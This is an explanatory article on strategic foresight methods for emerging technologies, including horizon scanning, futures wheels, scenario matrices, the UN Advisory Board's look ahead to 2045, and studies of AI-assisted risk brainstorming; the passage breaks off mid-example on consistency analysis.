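# Strategic foresight for emerging technologies: anticipating risks from systems not yet deployed

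## What foresight is and why it starts before a system exists

Strategic foresight is the structured study of possible futures to inform decisions that people must make now. Governments, armed forces, companies and international bodies use it when a decision will have effects for decades and past data is a poor guide to those decades. This is usually the case with emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence (AI). A ministry may have to settle a rule, a budget or a treaty position on a system that nobody has built yet.

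In *Work of the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters* (2024), the Secretary-General of the United Nations officially defined strategic foresight as "a structured method that helps to navigate uncertainty". Its aim is "understanding potential, probable and preferable futures to inform current actions", rather than prediction. The Secretary-General had asked the Board, a group of outside advisers on arms control, to study the risks that science and technology could bring by 2045. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) refers instead to possible, plausible and preferable futures. Replacing "probable" with "plausible" affects whether participants have to estimate likelihoods at all. Both definitions include "preferable", so participants also ask which future they would want.

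A forecast is narrower than foresight. It is a statement, usually with a probability and a date, that someone can later mark right or wrong. "There is a 30 per cent chance that an army will field this weapon before 2030" is a forecast. A scenario describes how the future could unfold. Planners write scenarios to test their plans, not to state what is likely. The two often appear together. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, presents four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), ranging from stagnation to acceleration, as well as forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute. Anyone can score the forecasts once their dates arrive, but the scenarios are weaker as evidence because they cover such a wide range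 of outcomes that they are much harder to prove wrong.

Many foresight methods date from the Cold War. In the 1950s, Olaf Helmer, Norman Dalkey and colleagues developed the Delphi method at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California that first worked for the US Air Force. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again over several rounds. In an early trial, specialists estimated how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cripple American arms production. Herman Kahn, also at RAND, wrote out imagined sequences of events that could lead to nuclear war, and helped make such scenarios a tool of military planning. Businesses later adopted scenarios too. In the early 1970s, a planning group around Pierre Wack at the oil company Shell wrote scenarios that included a sharp rise in the oil price, and the oil crisis of 1973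 made the group famous.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, made the standard argument for starting early. While a technology is young, governments can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) quotes him as saying that by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Factories, jobs, habits and laws have come to depend on the technology by then, so changing its design means changing them too. Ojanen and colleagues doubt that this Collingridge dilemma is more apparent anywhere else than in AI, whose risks are hard to forecast until companies have deployed the systems at scale. Legislators also need years to pass a law, and the systems change in the meantime.

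It would be natural to read the dilemma as a plea for better prediction. Collingridge put much of the weight elsewhere, on decisions that people can correct. Genus and Stirling complain that scholars cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the remedies, which include:

- keeping several technical options open, so that society does not depend on one;
- choosing technologies whose performance suffers little when someone has made a mistake;
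- managing entrenchment, the process by which a technology becomes hard to remove;
- preferring many small units of production to a few very large ones that need specialised and expensive infrastructure.

Sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless legislators renew it, apply the same idea to regulation. Genus and Stirling also note that the knowledge needed to avoid a big mistake may concern a whole class of similar decisions, even when nobody yet knows how the particular technology will work. On this view, people using foresight need to find out which of today's choices would be hard to undo, without having to know the future in detail.

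Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem for AI policy, the "evidence dilemma". General-purpose AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects takes time to collect and assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. Collingridge emphasizes ignorance at the early stage. In the evidence dilemma, acting early is itself risky, because a bad rule can become as hard to remove as a bad technology.

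The dilemma is sharper for some risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues find robust empirical evidence of harm from AI-generated media and of cybersecurity vulnerabilities. For risks from capabilities that do not exist yet, the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis. Several AI companies faced this problem in 2025. They released new models with additional safeguards because their tests before release could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would.

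### The case against speculation

Anticipation can also go wrong when people take their own scenarios too seriously. In *If and Then* (2007), the philosopher and historian of science Alfred Nordmann attacked a habit that had spread through debates on nanotechnology and human enhancement. Writers open with an "if", a technical development that is merely possible, and move to a "then", a consequence that demands attention at once, as though the development were no longer in doubt. Life extension is the clearest example. It is legitimate to say that if medicine could ever stop ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounts to murder. In the shortened version, anyone who doubts the research today is already complicit in murder, even though there is no new evidence that medicine can stop ageing.

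Extrapolated trends can have the same effect. Nordmann quotes the draft minutes of a workshop on brain–computer interfaces, which let totally paralysed patients spell out words by concentrating. The devices' speed had risen from 2 bits a minute in 2002 to 40 about four years later, and according to the minutes, similar progress might bring the speed of natural speech by 2020. In Nordmann's view there was no trend to extend, because progress in controlling a device by concentrating does not lead to communicating thoughts as one does in speech.

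Nordmann argues that ethical concern is scarce, so attention to incredible futures takes it away from technologies that are already changing lives. He considers the response to global warming a better model than the nanotechnology debate. The public and politicians first satisfied themselves that the warming trend was real or highly plausible, then looked for ways to slow it. No one called for an ethics of life under water. The burden of proof was on the people who raised the alarm, and Nordmann thinks the same should be true for new technologies.

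The climate example also supports the other side. Nordmann concedes that publics were probably not doing enough about warming, and Collingridge's late stage, with whole economies built around fossil fuels, partly explains why. Waiting for persuasive evidence did harm too. Probability alone is also a poor guide to which risks deserve attention. A harm with a one per cent chance of happening, if it is a thousand times as large as a certain one, counts for ten times as much in expectation.

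Nordmann's list of incredible futures has aged unevenly. It includes a proposal to adapt criminal law to machines that act on their own, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's claim that any picture of 2050 without human-level AI makes a big assumption. Nordmann treated Bostrom's claim as a slide from "we cannot be sure it is impossible" to "we must take it seriously". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models drafted and researchers checked, reports that prediction markets and models based on computing power put the central estimate for human-level AI in the 2030s. The list also includes an age of abundance through molecular manufacturing, which has not arrived. One list is weak evidence about speculation in general, but anyone who dismissed the futures that seemed incredible in 2007 would have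 dismissed the AI question along with the others.

It is still true that an event is not likely just because nobody can exclude it, and expected-value arithmetic gives no protection against a writer who imagines a larger harm. Armin Grunwald, who has written on the same debate, takes a position in between. He argues that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology if those who offer it make clear what kind of knowledge it is, but that it does not count as applied ethics. In foresight, scenario writers should therefore say what present evidence, if any, supports their starting assumption, and an official who summarises a scenario in a briefing must still present it as hypothetical. Nordmann later moved in a similar direction. By Genus and Stirling's account, he recommended in 2014 searching for alternative scenarios and technical options rather than comprehensive knowledge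 of the future. The Advisory Board took some of the same precautions. Its members warned against treating technological change as predetermined and insisted on discussing harms that were already visible, such as those from illicitly 3D-printed guns and commercial hacking tools.

### A capability, its deployment and a changed society

People who disagree about the future are often talking about different events. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages. A capability exists once a single system has it, most likely inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when people have integrated the capability into widely used products or workflows. Society has begun to change when the effects are measurable in productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states. A computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour before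 2045 can therefore both be right.

The gaps between these events vary widely. In American manufacturing, the gap between adopting electricity and seeing productivity gains across the sector was two to four decades. The gap between ChatGPT's release and its reaching 100 million users was within two months. Because the first figure measures the time from adoption to economic effect and the second the time from release to adoption, the common comparison between them does not show that everything now happens faster. Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of leading AI systems but found no effect on overall employment in the early evidence. Demand for early-career workers had, however, weakened in some exposed occupations, such as writing.

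Which event matters depends on the decision. Sarma and colleagues advise that safety and security measures follow capability, since a dangerous capability can do harm before it is widely used, while labour and education policy can follow the economic effects. With weapons, availability sometimes matters more than new capability. A commercial drone carrying explosives requires no scientific breakthrough, so a panel looking only for new capabilities would have missed it. The Advisory Board worried about it because such equipment is easy to get and can destroy much larger military hardware.

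### Who uses foresight, and which methods

Diplomats who work on arms control have a particular need for early warning, because treaties take years to negotiate and are meant to last for decades. They work in what the UN calls the disarmament machinery, the bodies and treaty meetings in which states discuss and negotiate limits on weapons. A few names recur throughout the subject:

- The First Committee is the part of the UN General Assembly in which all member states debate disarmament and vote on draft resolutions every autumn.
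- The Disarmament Commission, also open to all member states, deliberates and makes recommendations, and it put emerging technologies on its agenda for 2024–2026.
- The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty of 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and it is the home of an expert group on lethal autonomous weapons.
- The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological and toxin weapons.
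- The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 does the same for chemical weapons and has its own inspectors.
- The UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) studies these questions for states, and with the UN's disarmament office it designed the Advisory Board's exercise.

National governments also use foresight. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, searched national AI strategies for eight foresight methods, which gives a rough count of the methods governments use for AI.

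| Method | What it involves | Share of strategies |
|---|---|---|
| Expert panel | Specialists discuss a question and give their judgement | 80% |
| Horizon scanning | A systematic search for early signs of developments that may matter later | 65% |
| Scenario development | Accounts of how the future could unfold | 55% |
| Technology roadmapping | A plan of the technical steps towards a goal | 45% |
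| Trend extrapolation | Extending a measured trend into the future | 40% |
| Participatory workshop | People from outside the expert community join the discussion | 35% |
| Delphi | An anonymous expert survey in several rounds | 25% |
| Cross-impact analysis | Estimates of how one event would change the chances of others | 20% |

These percentages come from a small sample. Azin and Zandhessami give its size as "15-20" strategies, but their table lists 20, which is presumably right because every percentage is a multiple of five. If so, 80 per cent means sixteen countries and 25 per cent means five. The gap between expert panels and Delphi is large enough to take seriously, but trend extrapolation and workshops differ by only one country. Azin and Zandhessami describe the sample as running to 2025, but every strategy in the table dates from 2017 to 2021, before the release of ChatGPT, and half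 of them are European.

The coding is the larger problem. Two researchers read each document, and their agreement was acceptable (a kappa of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give). However, they counted a method as present even when a strategy applied it without naming it. Some of the sixteen countries may only have consulted specialists in a way that looked to the coders like a panel. The table is best read as a ranking of practices, in which asking experts is common and more structured ways of asking them are rare.

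### Three tests for an exercise

One can judge a foresight exercise by whether it was accurate, whether it was well made, and whether it changed a decision. A method's inclusion in a strategy document does not show that it worked.

Accuracy is easiest to check for forecasts, but even a forecast may influence its own outcome, an effect known as reflexivity. Nordmann gives the example of Moore's Law, the expectation that computer chips would improve at a steady exponential rate. The industry adopted it as a roadmap and so helped make it true. A warning can instead prevent what it predicts. If states ban a weapon because a panel foresaw its dangers, the dangers never appear and the panel looks wrong.

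People can judge whether a foresight exercise was well made without waiting to see what happens. For a study that looks to 2045, they will have little else to judge it by for years. They can ask who took part, whether the participants judged independently before hearing one another, whether the organisers recorded reasons and disagreements, and whether another group could repeat the steps.

An accurate and careful foresight exercise may still have no influence. Sarma and colleagues write that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts, partly because forecasts seldom show what difference their decisions could make. A minister told that an event has a 20 per cent chance of happening still does not know whether a new law would reduce that chance to 5 per cent. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend conditional questions, in which forecasters estimate how a timeline or a capability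 would change under different policies.

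## Expert panels that scan for coming technologies and their effects

Expert panels were the most common foresight method in the national AI strategies that Azin and Zandhessami coded. But a panel can be little more than a meeting, and people in meetings tend to return to what they already worry about. A panel can use horizon scanning to find developments that few people have noticed yet, then pick one and use a futures wheel to work out what might follow from it.

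### How a horizon scan works

People who run horizon scans call the early, often ambiguous signs they look for "weak signals". One could be a laboratory result, a patent, an unusual purchase by an army or a smuggler's new trick. Organisers vary the details, but a full scan usually goes like this:

1. Participants gather signals. They search their own fields, ask colleagues and write a short note on each development, with the evidence for it.
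2. The organisers merge duplicates and circulate a long list, which often has dozens of items.
3. Each participant privately scores every item for novelty, likelihood and impact.
4. The group meets to discuss the items with the highest scores. Organisers often ask someone from another field to look into an item beforehand and argue against it.
5. Participants score the items again in private, and the best-scoring ones make the shortlist.

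The private scoring, which comes from the Delphi method, stops a senior member from deciding the result by speaking first. The novelty score separates a scan from an ordinary list of risks. A pandemic would score highly for likelihood and impact, but health ministries already plan for one, so it would not make the shortlist.

Averaging the scores can eliminate the early signs that the panel is meant to find. Suppose ten people score each item out of 1,000. A specialist who has seen the experiment behind one item gives it 900, and the other nine, who have never heard of it, give it 100 each. Its average is 180, so it loses to an item that all ten found mildly interesting and scored at 300. An early sign is the sort of thing that only one member will have come across. The discussion gives that specialist a chance to persuade the others before they score again. Organisers can also let each member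 keep one item that would otherwise be dropped.

Some scans leave out the scoring. For *Anticipatory Data Governance in the Age of AI*, Zable and Verhulst (2026) brought together nineteen senior practitioners from governments, international bodies, companies and research institutes for two workshops on the future of data policy. Participants named developments they thought people were overlooking, discussed what was driving them, and looked for counter-examples in their own work. One of their cases was a navigation app in Taiwan that showed drivers an accurate countdown at red lights. The official timings were on protected government networks and had not been released, but the company had inferred them from the GPS traces of vehicles stopping and starting. The case is small, but it undermines the basic assumption in data law that whoever controls a dataset controls the knowledge in it.

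To narrow such cases to a shortlist, Zable and Verhulst kept the themes that came up in both workshops and among people from several kinds of institution, and dropped anything that reflected a single institution's circumstances. Seven signals remained, including the growing share of public data read by machines rather than people. Their rule filters out individual preoccupations, but it has the same drawback as averaging. Once people from the World Bank, Microsoft and the Brazilian government are all talking about a development, it is no longer a very weak signal. Zable and Verhulst give no probabilities, and they acknowledge that participants may have deferred to high-status colleagues or settled on the concerns of the moment.

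### A scan that its organisers checked ten years later

People who run scans rarely go back to see what became of their lists, but the conservation biologist William Sutherland and colleagues did. In 2009 they ran the first global horizon scan for conservation and picked 15 emerging issues that could affect biodiversity. Their 2019 review, *Ten Years On*, found that five of the issues had become widely important, including microplastic pollution, synthetic meat and the use of mobile sensors to monitor the environment. Six had had moderate effects, one had had little effect and three had not emerged. Most of the 15 issues had also gained attention from the 12 conservation organisations the review covered.

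Eleven out of fifteen is a respectable result, but it is hard to say how good. Sutherland led both the scan and the review, so the scanners were largely assessing their own work. They also followed up only the issues they had chosen. If seven in ten of the rejected issues had also turned out to matter, the scoring would have added almost nothing. The review also does not show which issues the participants missed altogether. Organisers of future scans could cheaply test whether the scoring helps by keeping the long list and having outsiders review all of it without knowing which issues were selected.

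Including the three issues that never emerged was not necessarily a mistake. Suppose watching an issue takes one unit of effort, and dealing with it unprepared takes ten. Any issue with more than a one in ten chance of happening is then worth watching, and many of the issues on such a list will come to nothing. If every item on a shortlist came true, the panel was probably too cautious about what it included.

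It is unclear how far this record applies to weapons. Ecologists publish their findings, and anyone could read about microplastics in the scientific literature. Military laboratories keep many of their results secret, so a panel working from open sources will see fewer signals and see them later.

### The futures wheel

A shortlist of technologies to watch does not show officials why each one matters. The American futurist Jerome Glenn devised the futures wheel in the early 1970s to help groups think about consequences. Participants write one development in the middle of a large sheet and its direct, or first-order, effects in a ring around it. They then write the effects of each of those, the second-order effects, in a second ring, and repeat the process for a third. *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment* (Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia, 2026) describes a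 version in which the group adds an effect only if everyone agrees that it is plausible.

Take this as the seed: AI analysis of satellite images makes mobile missile launchers easy to find. Russia and China keep some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks, which survive by moving and hiding. A country whose launchers are hard to find can afford to wait in a crisis, because it will still be able to retaliate after an attack. Three branches of a wheel could look like this:

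| Branch | First-order effect | Second-order effect | Third-order effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | An enemy could destroy the launchers at the start of a war | In a crisis, the owner scatters its launchers early and allows less time for a decision to fire | A false alarm is more likely to end in the use of nuclear weapons |
| Hiding | The owner builds decoys and tunnels, and learns to fool the image software | When hiding fails, the owner prepares to jam or destroy satellites | Civilians lose satellite services in a crisis that has nothing to do with them |
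| Verification | Other states and private groups can count the launchers | Rivals can agree to limit mobile missiles, because each can check on the other | Some governments restrict sales of satellite images to protect their own forces |

The Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters discussed parts of the attack and verification branches. In its interim report, which the United Nations published in July 2024, members worried that combining AI with nuclear weapons could make states feel compelled to strike first. A year later, they wrote that AI analysis of satellite images could improve the monitoring of nuclear arsenals, and that public access to the images could let civil society groups help. Putting both branches on one sheet helps a diplomat see where they conflict. A state that jams satellites to protect its launchers also stops monitors from using those satellites to check compliance with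 a treaty. One remedy is a rule against interfering with monitoring satellites, which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted in their 1972 arms control agreements.

However, a futures wheel can easily mislead its readers. If every entry leads to four more, three rings hold 84 effects (4 + 16 + 64), far more than a group can discuss with care. Third-order effects also look as certain on the finished wheel as first-order ones, though they are much less so. If each step has an even chance of following from the one before, a third-order effect has only a one in eight chance of happening, even if the development at the center occurs.

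The seed may be wrong. A launcher truck spotted in a photograph can drive away before a missile arrives, so an attacker would need to track nearly all the launchers continuously, which is much harder than spotting them. A group that has spent an afternoon working out a seed's consequences is not well placed to doubt it, and Nordmann's complaint about an "if" that quietly becomes a "then" applies here. Writing the main reason for doubt next to the seed and each link would help, though it would slow the exercise.

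### The Advisory Board looks to 2045

The Advisory Board's exercise is the fullest use of the wheel in disarmament so far. The Secretary-General asked the Board to identify trends in science and technology that matter for peace and security, explore how they interact with weapon systems, trace their "cascading effects", and suggest ways to govern them. The exercise looks ahead to 2045, the UN's centenary.

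The Board had 15 appointed members, plus the director of UNIDIR, who was a member by virtue of the post. Shorna-Kay Richards, Jamaica's ambassador to Japan, chaired it. Most of the others were diplomats, lawyers or scholars of international relations. They included Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the New START nuclear treaty for the United States, and Federica Mogherini, formerly the European Union's foreign policy chief. No member's listed post was in the natural sciences or engineering, so the Board relied on briefings for technical knowledge. Its speakers included an AI researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, a Czech specialist in quantum technology, and staff of the bodies that implement the nuclear, chemical and biological treaties. The Board met four times between January 2024 and June 2025, for three days each time.

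UNIDIR and the UN's Office for Disarmament Affairs weighed several methods and chose futures wheels because these allow a systematic search for direct and indirect effects, good and bad, and end with a map of possible responses. The method clearly suited a request about cascading effects. It also suits a panel of diplomats, who are better placed to say how a rival state would react to a new sensor than when engineers will perfect it. UNIDIR has separately worked on scenarios for international security in 2045.

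Members began by mapping the technologies relevant to weapons and warfare. By the final report, which the United Nations published in July 2025, the list had eight entries:

- information and communications technology;
- data science;
- AI;
- quantum technologies;
- autonomy;
- biotechnology;
- space and aerospace technologies;
- materials technologies, including the 3D printing of small arms.

They then looked at broader trends. The interim report listed five, and the final report listed three: growing dependence on digital technologies, data and automation; the changing role of companies, research institutions and other non-state actors; and the convergence of new technologies with one another and with existing weapons. Members worried most about convergence, especially the combination of AI with autonomous weapons, the life sciences, communications technology in outer space, and nuclear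 weapon systems.

Several of the Board's conclusions trace how one effect leads to another, as a futures wheel does. Autonomous weapons let a state fight without risking its own soldiers, so governments may go to war more readily, and the resulting wars may be harder to stop. New technologies also need minerals, and a scramble for them could deepen inequality between regions, exhaust the supply and even set off armed conflict. However, the Board did not separate first-order effects from later ones in its reports or publish the reasoning behind each link. Outsiders cannot tell which effects all members thought plausible and which came from one member.

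The two-year programme allowed members to consider new warnings as they emerged. In December 2024, between the members' second and third sessions, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against creating mirror bacteria, synthetic organisms built from mirror images of the molecules found in natural life. Immune systems might not recognise them. The Board included the danger in its final report seven months later.

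The Board also came to see artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or surpasses people across most intellectual tasks, as a more urgent concern. In 2024 one member, the former French diplomat Jean-Marie Guéhenno, told colleagues that AGI was "still a long way off". Gottemoeller was more worried because nuclear deterrence depends on each side being able to predict the other's decisions, which AGI could make less predictable. In its final report, the Board wrote of "unpredictable and potentially existential risks" and of large-scale harm if such a system were poorly controlled. Members expected that governments, scientists and companies would have to discuss safeguards, such as "kill switches", before AGI became widespread.

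### What the Board recommended

The Board grouped its 17 recommendations into five "pathways".

| Pathway | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| International law | 5 | States should check that new weapons are lawful, and share how they do so |
| Opportunities and risks | 2 | States should seek a common way of sorting technologies by risk |
| Existing forums | 3 | States should discuss military AI in the First Committee |
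| Preparedness and training | 3 | States should ask and pay UNIDIR to build a database of good practices |
| Companies, scientists and the public | 4 | The Secretary-General should consider convening a summit before 2030 |

Fourteen of the 17 recommendations are for member states, and most are to discuss, share or assess something. This is normal for an advisory body whose members come from rival powers, but a government could follow nearly all of these recommendations without changing any weapons programme. None of the 17 mentions AGI, even though the Board had called its risks potentially existential. If the central estimates for human-level AI that Sarma and colleagues reported are roughly right, AGI will arrive, and governments will need the safeguards, well before the Board's target year.

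The Board also considered proposing a permanent UN body to monitor advances in science and technology that bear on peace and security, but members decided that the idea needed more discussion and left it out of the recommendations. They had seemed closer to proposing one halfway through the exercise. The disarmament yearbook of UNODA, the Office for Disarmament Affairs, records that in 2024 the Board stressed a growing need for the UN to analyse such advances systematically. The Board instead suggested regular meetings among the chairs of existing scientific advisory bodies, such as those that serve the weapons treaties. It also asked the Secretary-General to have it return to military technology in a later programme of work. A horizon scan is most useful when the same people repeat it, because they can then see which signals have grown stronger, but the Board's recommendations do not guarantee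 that anyone will repeat this one.

A more basic weakness is that the Board gave no probabilities and did not rank the risks. Apart from its target year, it set a future date for only one action, the summit. Members wrote about what "could" happen both with AGI and with illicit 3D-printed guns, which were already killing people. A foreign ministry with two people to spare for emerging technologies could not tell from the report which technologies to assign them to. In 2024 members had discussed a matrix for deciding which technologies to monitor, regulate or prohibit. They would have had to rank the technologies to fill it in, but the final report left that sorting to states. Consensus may explain this, since fifteen people from rival countries can agree that a technology carries risks much more easily than they can agree that it is riskier than another.

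Another UN panel, the High-level Advisory Body on AI, did produce a ranking. The Secretary-General set it up in 2023, and it surveyed 348 experts from 68 countries for its 2024 report *Governing AI for Humanity*. About seven in ten were concerned or very concerned that harm from AI would become substantially more serious or widespread over the following 18 months. Damage to the integrity of information and the use of AI by states in armed conflict ranked near the top, each worrying roughly three-quarters of the respondents.

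The survey reached over twenty times as many people as sat on the Advisory Board, and its results are much easier to compare, but the respondents did not debate with one another. Their level of concern was also not a forecast, since someone can be very concerned about a likely nuisance or an unlikely catastrophe, and the percentages do not distinguish between them. The 18 months ended in late 2025, yet nobody can mark the answers right or wrong, because the question did not define "substantially more serious". The experts took part by invitation, so the percentages describe the people who answered rather than the whole field. Combining the two designs would be better than using either alone, with a survey first to find where experts disagree and a panel afterwards to discuss why.

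### A warning about encryption with an incomplete cause

The Board's foresight can already be checked in one early case. In 2025 its members observed that rapid advances in quantum computing could undermine the encryption that protects military communications and critical infrastructure. Quantum computers use the physics of very small particles to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers, and a large enough one could break some of the most widely used encryption. The Board noted that states had no negotiating process devoted to quantum technologies and international security.

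In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing unreleased models had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies had reported the flaws to the US government and said they posed no immediate threat to the public.

The Board listed AI among its technologies and encryption among the things at risk, but did not connect them. It is still unclear how much it missed, because the companies named no algorithms and did not say whether an attacker would need a quantum computer to exploit the flaws. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reported that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but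 also declined to say whether quantum computers were involved. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes a US National Security Agency notice that listed the threat "alongside the existing concerns about quantum computing", which suggests but does not establish that the danger is separate.

An earlier signal appeared on 28 July 2026, a year after the Board's final report and four months before the larger announcement. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described how the company's researchers had used an AI model to improve attacks on two cryptographic algorithms. One was HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and the other was a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use, but the work was a good example of a weak signal that anyone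 still scanning could have picked up.

The incomplete cause matters less because the remedy is the same. Governments and companies need to move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI say that the new findings do not affect the US standards for it. A ministry that heeded the Board's warning and moved early is therefore better protected, but it may have waited if it thought it had until someone built a large quantum computer. Whitehouse told journalists that the argument that such machines "may never turn up" was no defence for missing the British deadlines, which require the highest-priority systems to move by the end of 2030. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their own systems in the first half of 2027.

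Panels could guard against this kind of error by starting some of their wheels from a failure rather than a technology. If the seed is "widely used encryption stops working", members can work outwards to the effects as usual, then backwards to possible causes, such as a quantum computer, a mathematical discovery, a stolen key or a software flaw. They can then see that a quick way to replace encryption would help with most of these, whichever comes first.

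### Using AI to find the effects

An AI system might help a panel find links it has missed between items on its own lists. Govers and colleagues tested something close to this in 2025. They ran ten workshops in which 54 people listed the benefits and risks of an AI product and ways to reduce the risks. Some teams worked on a chatbot that offers companionship and others on a system for allocating donated kidneys. Half of the teams had an AI assistant, built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that gave hints on request, refined ideas, sorted them into groups and brought up real incidents. Two of the chatbot teams had only a blank sheet. The other teams used either a futures wheel or an empathy map, which describes what a particular person affected by the product would see, think and feel.

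For the chatbot, the teams with AI listed 242 benefits, risks and remedies, against 163 for the teams without it. Raters who worked in law or AI engineering judged the AI-assisted teams' risks to be more plausible (3.86 against 3.56 on a five-point scale) and more severe, but no more novel. For the kidney system, the AI-assisted teams listed 138 items against 98. (Govers and colleagues report this increase as 22 per cent, but the counts in their table imply 41 per cent.) The raters found little difference in quality there, except that the AI-assisted teams' risks were more distinctive and their remedies more effective. The structured methods did clearly better than the blank sheet, and there is little other direct evidence that a futures wheel improves on ordinary brainstorming.

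The evidence is thin, however. Ten workshops covered ten combinations of product, method and AI assistance, so each combination had one team. One unusually talkative or well-informed team could account for much of the difference between two combinations. The raters judged whether a risk seemed plausible, and nobody will know for years whether they were right. GPT-4.1 is also far behind current models, so the weak result on the specialised topic may be a poor guide to what a panel could get from AI today.

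For foresight, the kinds of ideas matter more than the number. Govers and colleagues noticed that people tended to suggest long-term risks to whole systems, which make up the outer rings of a wheel, while the AI mostly suggested risks from the model's own capabilities and limitations. Fewer than a quarter of the final ideas came directly from the AI. Participants disliked an early version that interrupted them with suggestions, and one called it "patronising". They preferred to think first and ask the AI for help when they were stuck, or to have it sort the sticky notes.

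The assistant also left members of AI-assisted teams less anxious after assessing the chatbot, more confident that they could assess its risks, and more willing to recommend it to a friend. Govers and colleagues count this as a benefit, but it could equally be a problem. These teams had just produced a longer list of more severe risks, and a panel that finds the exercise reassuring may press less hard for safeguards. One participant said that when time was short, the team became "less critical of what the tool said". To avoid this, organisers could introduce the AI only after members have written down their own ideas, and leave enough time to challenge its suggestions.

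## How scenarios of the future are built

Scenario builders change many things at once and describe several complete worlds, so that officials can ask whether a treaty or a budget would still make sense in each. A futures wheel, by contrast, traces the effects of one development while the rest of the world stays much as it is.

### Two uncertainties, four stories

The standard way to build scenarios is also one of the quickest. Alberta CoLab's *Scenario Matrix*, a guide from the Canadian province, divides it into five steps. A group lists uncertainties, picks the two that are most uncertain and would have the most impact, and chooses plausible extremes for each. It then draws the two uncertainties as crossing axes and writes a story for each of the four quadrants.

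Suppose a ministry planning for autonomous weapons builds scenarios from two uncertainties, the weapons' price and whether the major powers accept binding limits. If the weapons are expensive and the powers accept limits, inspectors have only a few countries to watch. If the weapons are cheap and the powers accept limits, armies may comply while armed groups build their own. Without limits, expensive weapons lead to a race between a few rich armies, and cheap ones spread to almost everyone. From these scenarios, the ministry learns that a treaty between states may not be enough. Futuribles' *Scenario Building*, a short description from a French foresight journal, recommends the technique for checking that a policy works in a range of conditions.

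Factors that are not on an axis get less attention. The group has to fill in the economy, the climate and domestic politics by intuition, and Seeve and Vilkkumaa (2022), in *Identifying and visualizing a diverse set of plausible scenarios for strategic planning*, note that large problems have more interactions than people can keep in mind. Working from extremes can also polarise a group's thinking. FoAM's *2x2 Uncertainty*, a guide for practitioners, notes that the technique tends to produce exaggerated versions of the present. The example above has this fault, since diplomats already argue about both price and limits. Ramirez and Wilkinson (2014), in *Rethinking the 2×2 scenario method*, found that interpretations of the method vary significantly even within a single school of scenario planning. Yet the alternatives are not widely used, and Roth et al. (2024) describe scenarios built from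 many factors as rare.

### Six steps to 2045

UNIDIR built one of these rarer sets. In UNIDIR's *Road-Mapping the Future of International Peace and Security Starts Today* (2022), the leaders of the project wrote that foresight had yet to reach multilateral talks on disarmament. The Conference on Disarmament, the only permanent body for negotiating disarmament treaties, had made no progress since the mid-1990s. They chose 2045 as the target year, as the Advisory Board on Disarmament Matters later did for its futures wheels. Sarah Grand-Clément, one of the leaders, explained the procedure in a methodology report, *International Security in 2045* (Grand-Clément, 2024). It had six steps:

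1. The project team recruited 15 core experts, and seven more joined for particular tasks. Their fields included disarmament, healthcare, economics, climate and emerging technology. Some worked at UNIDIR, and the three members of the project team took part themselves.
2. The team and the experts listed 73 factors that shape the world, in eight categories: international relations (11), conflict and violence (12), people and society (19), economy (7), energy (3), environment (4), health (4) and technology (13). They worded each factor neutrally, for example "social cohesion" rather than "low social cohesion".
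3. Each expert scored how strongly every factor influences every other, from 0 to 3, and software identified the factors that drive the rest. After merging similar ones, the team had 31. It kept 14 automatically, and the experts' votes on the other 17 decided the last six places.
4. For each of the 20 remaining factors, the team wrote between three and five projections, which are alternative ways the factor could have developed by 2045. Only one projection for each factor can be true in any scenario.
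5. The experts scored how well each projection fits with each projection of every other factor. A 5 meant highly consistent, a 3 meant unrelated and a 1 meant inconsistent. They had to judge whether both could logically be true at once, and to ignore how likely that was.
6. Software searched for sets of projections that fitted together well, then grouped similar sets into clusters. This produced five raw scenarios, and the team wrote a story around each.

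The work ran from September 2022 to March 2023 and took each expert about 28 hours.

The experts disagreed on many of the influence scores in step 3. In over 2,200 of the grid's more than 5,000 cells, at least one expert had entered a 0 and another a 3. Two people are enough to produce such a gap, so many of these disagreements may have been minor. The workshop had time to discuss only the 14 pairs of factors on which the group was most evenly split. The three members of the project team settled the rest, consulting particular experts where necessary, and did the same for most of the disputed scores in step 5, so they made many of the decisions that went into the software.

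### Which outcomes fit together

Consistency analysis, the scoring in step 5, is easiest to follow with a small example. Take three factors with two projections each:

- States prefer to work together, or to act alone.
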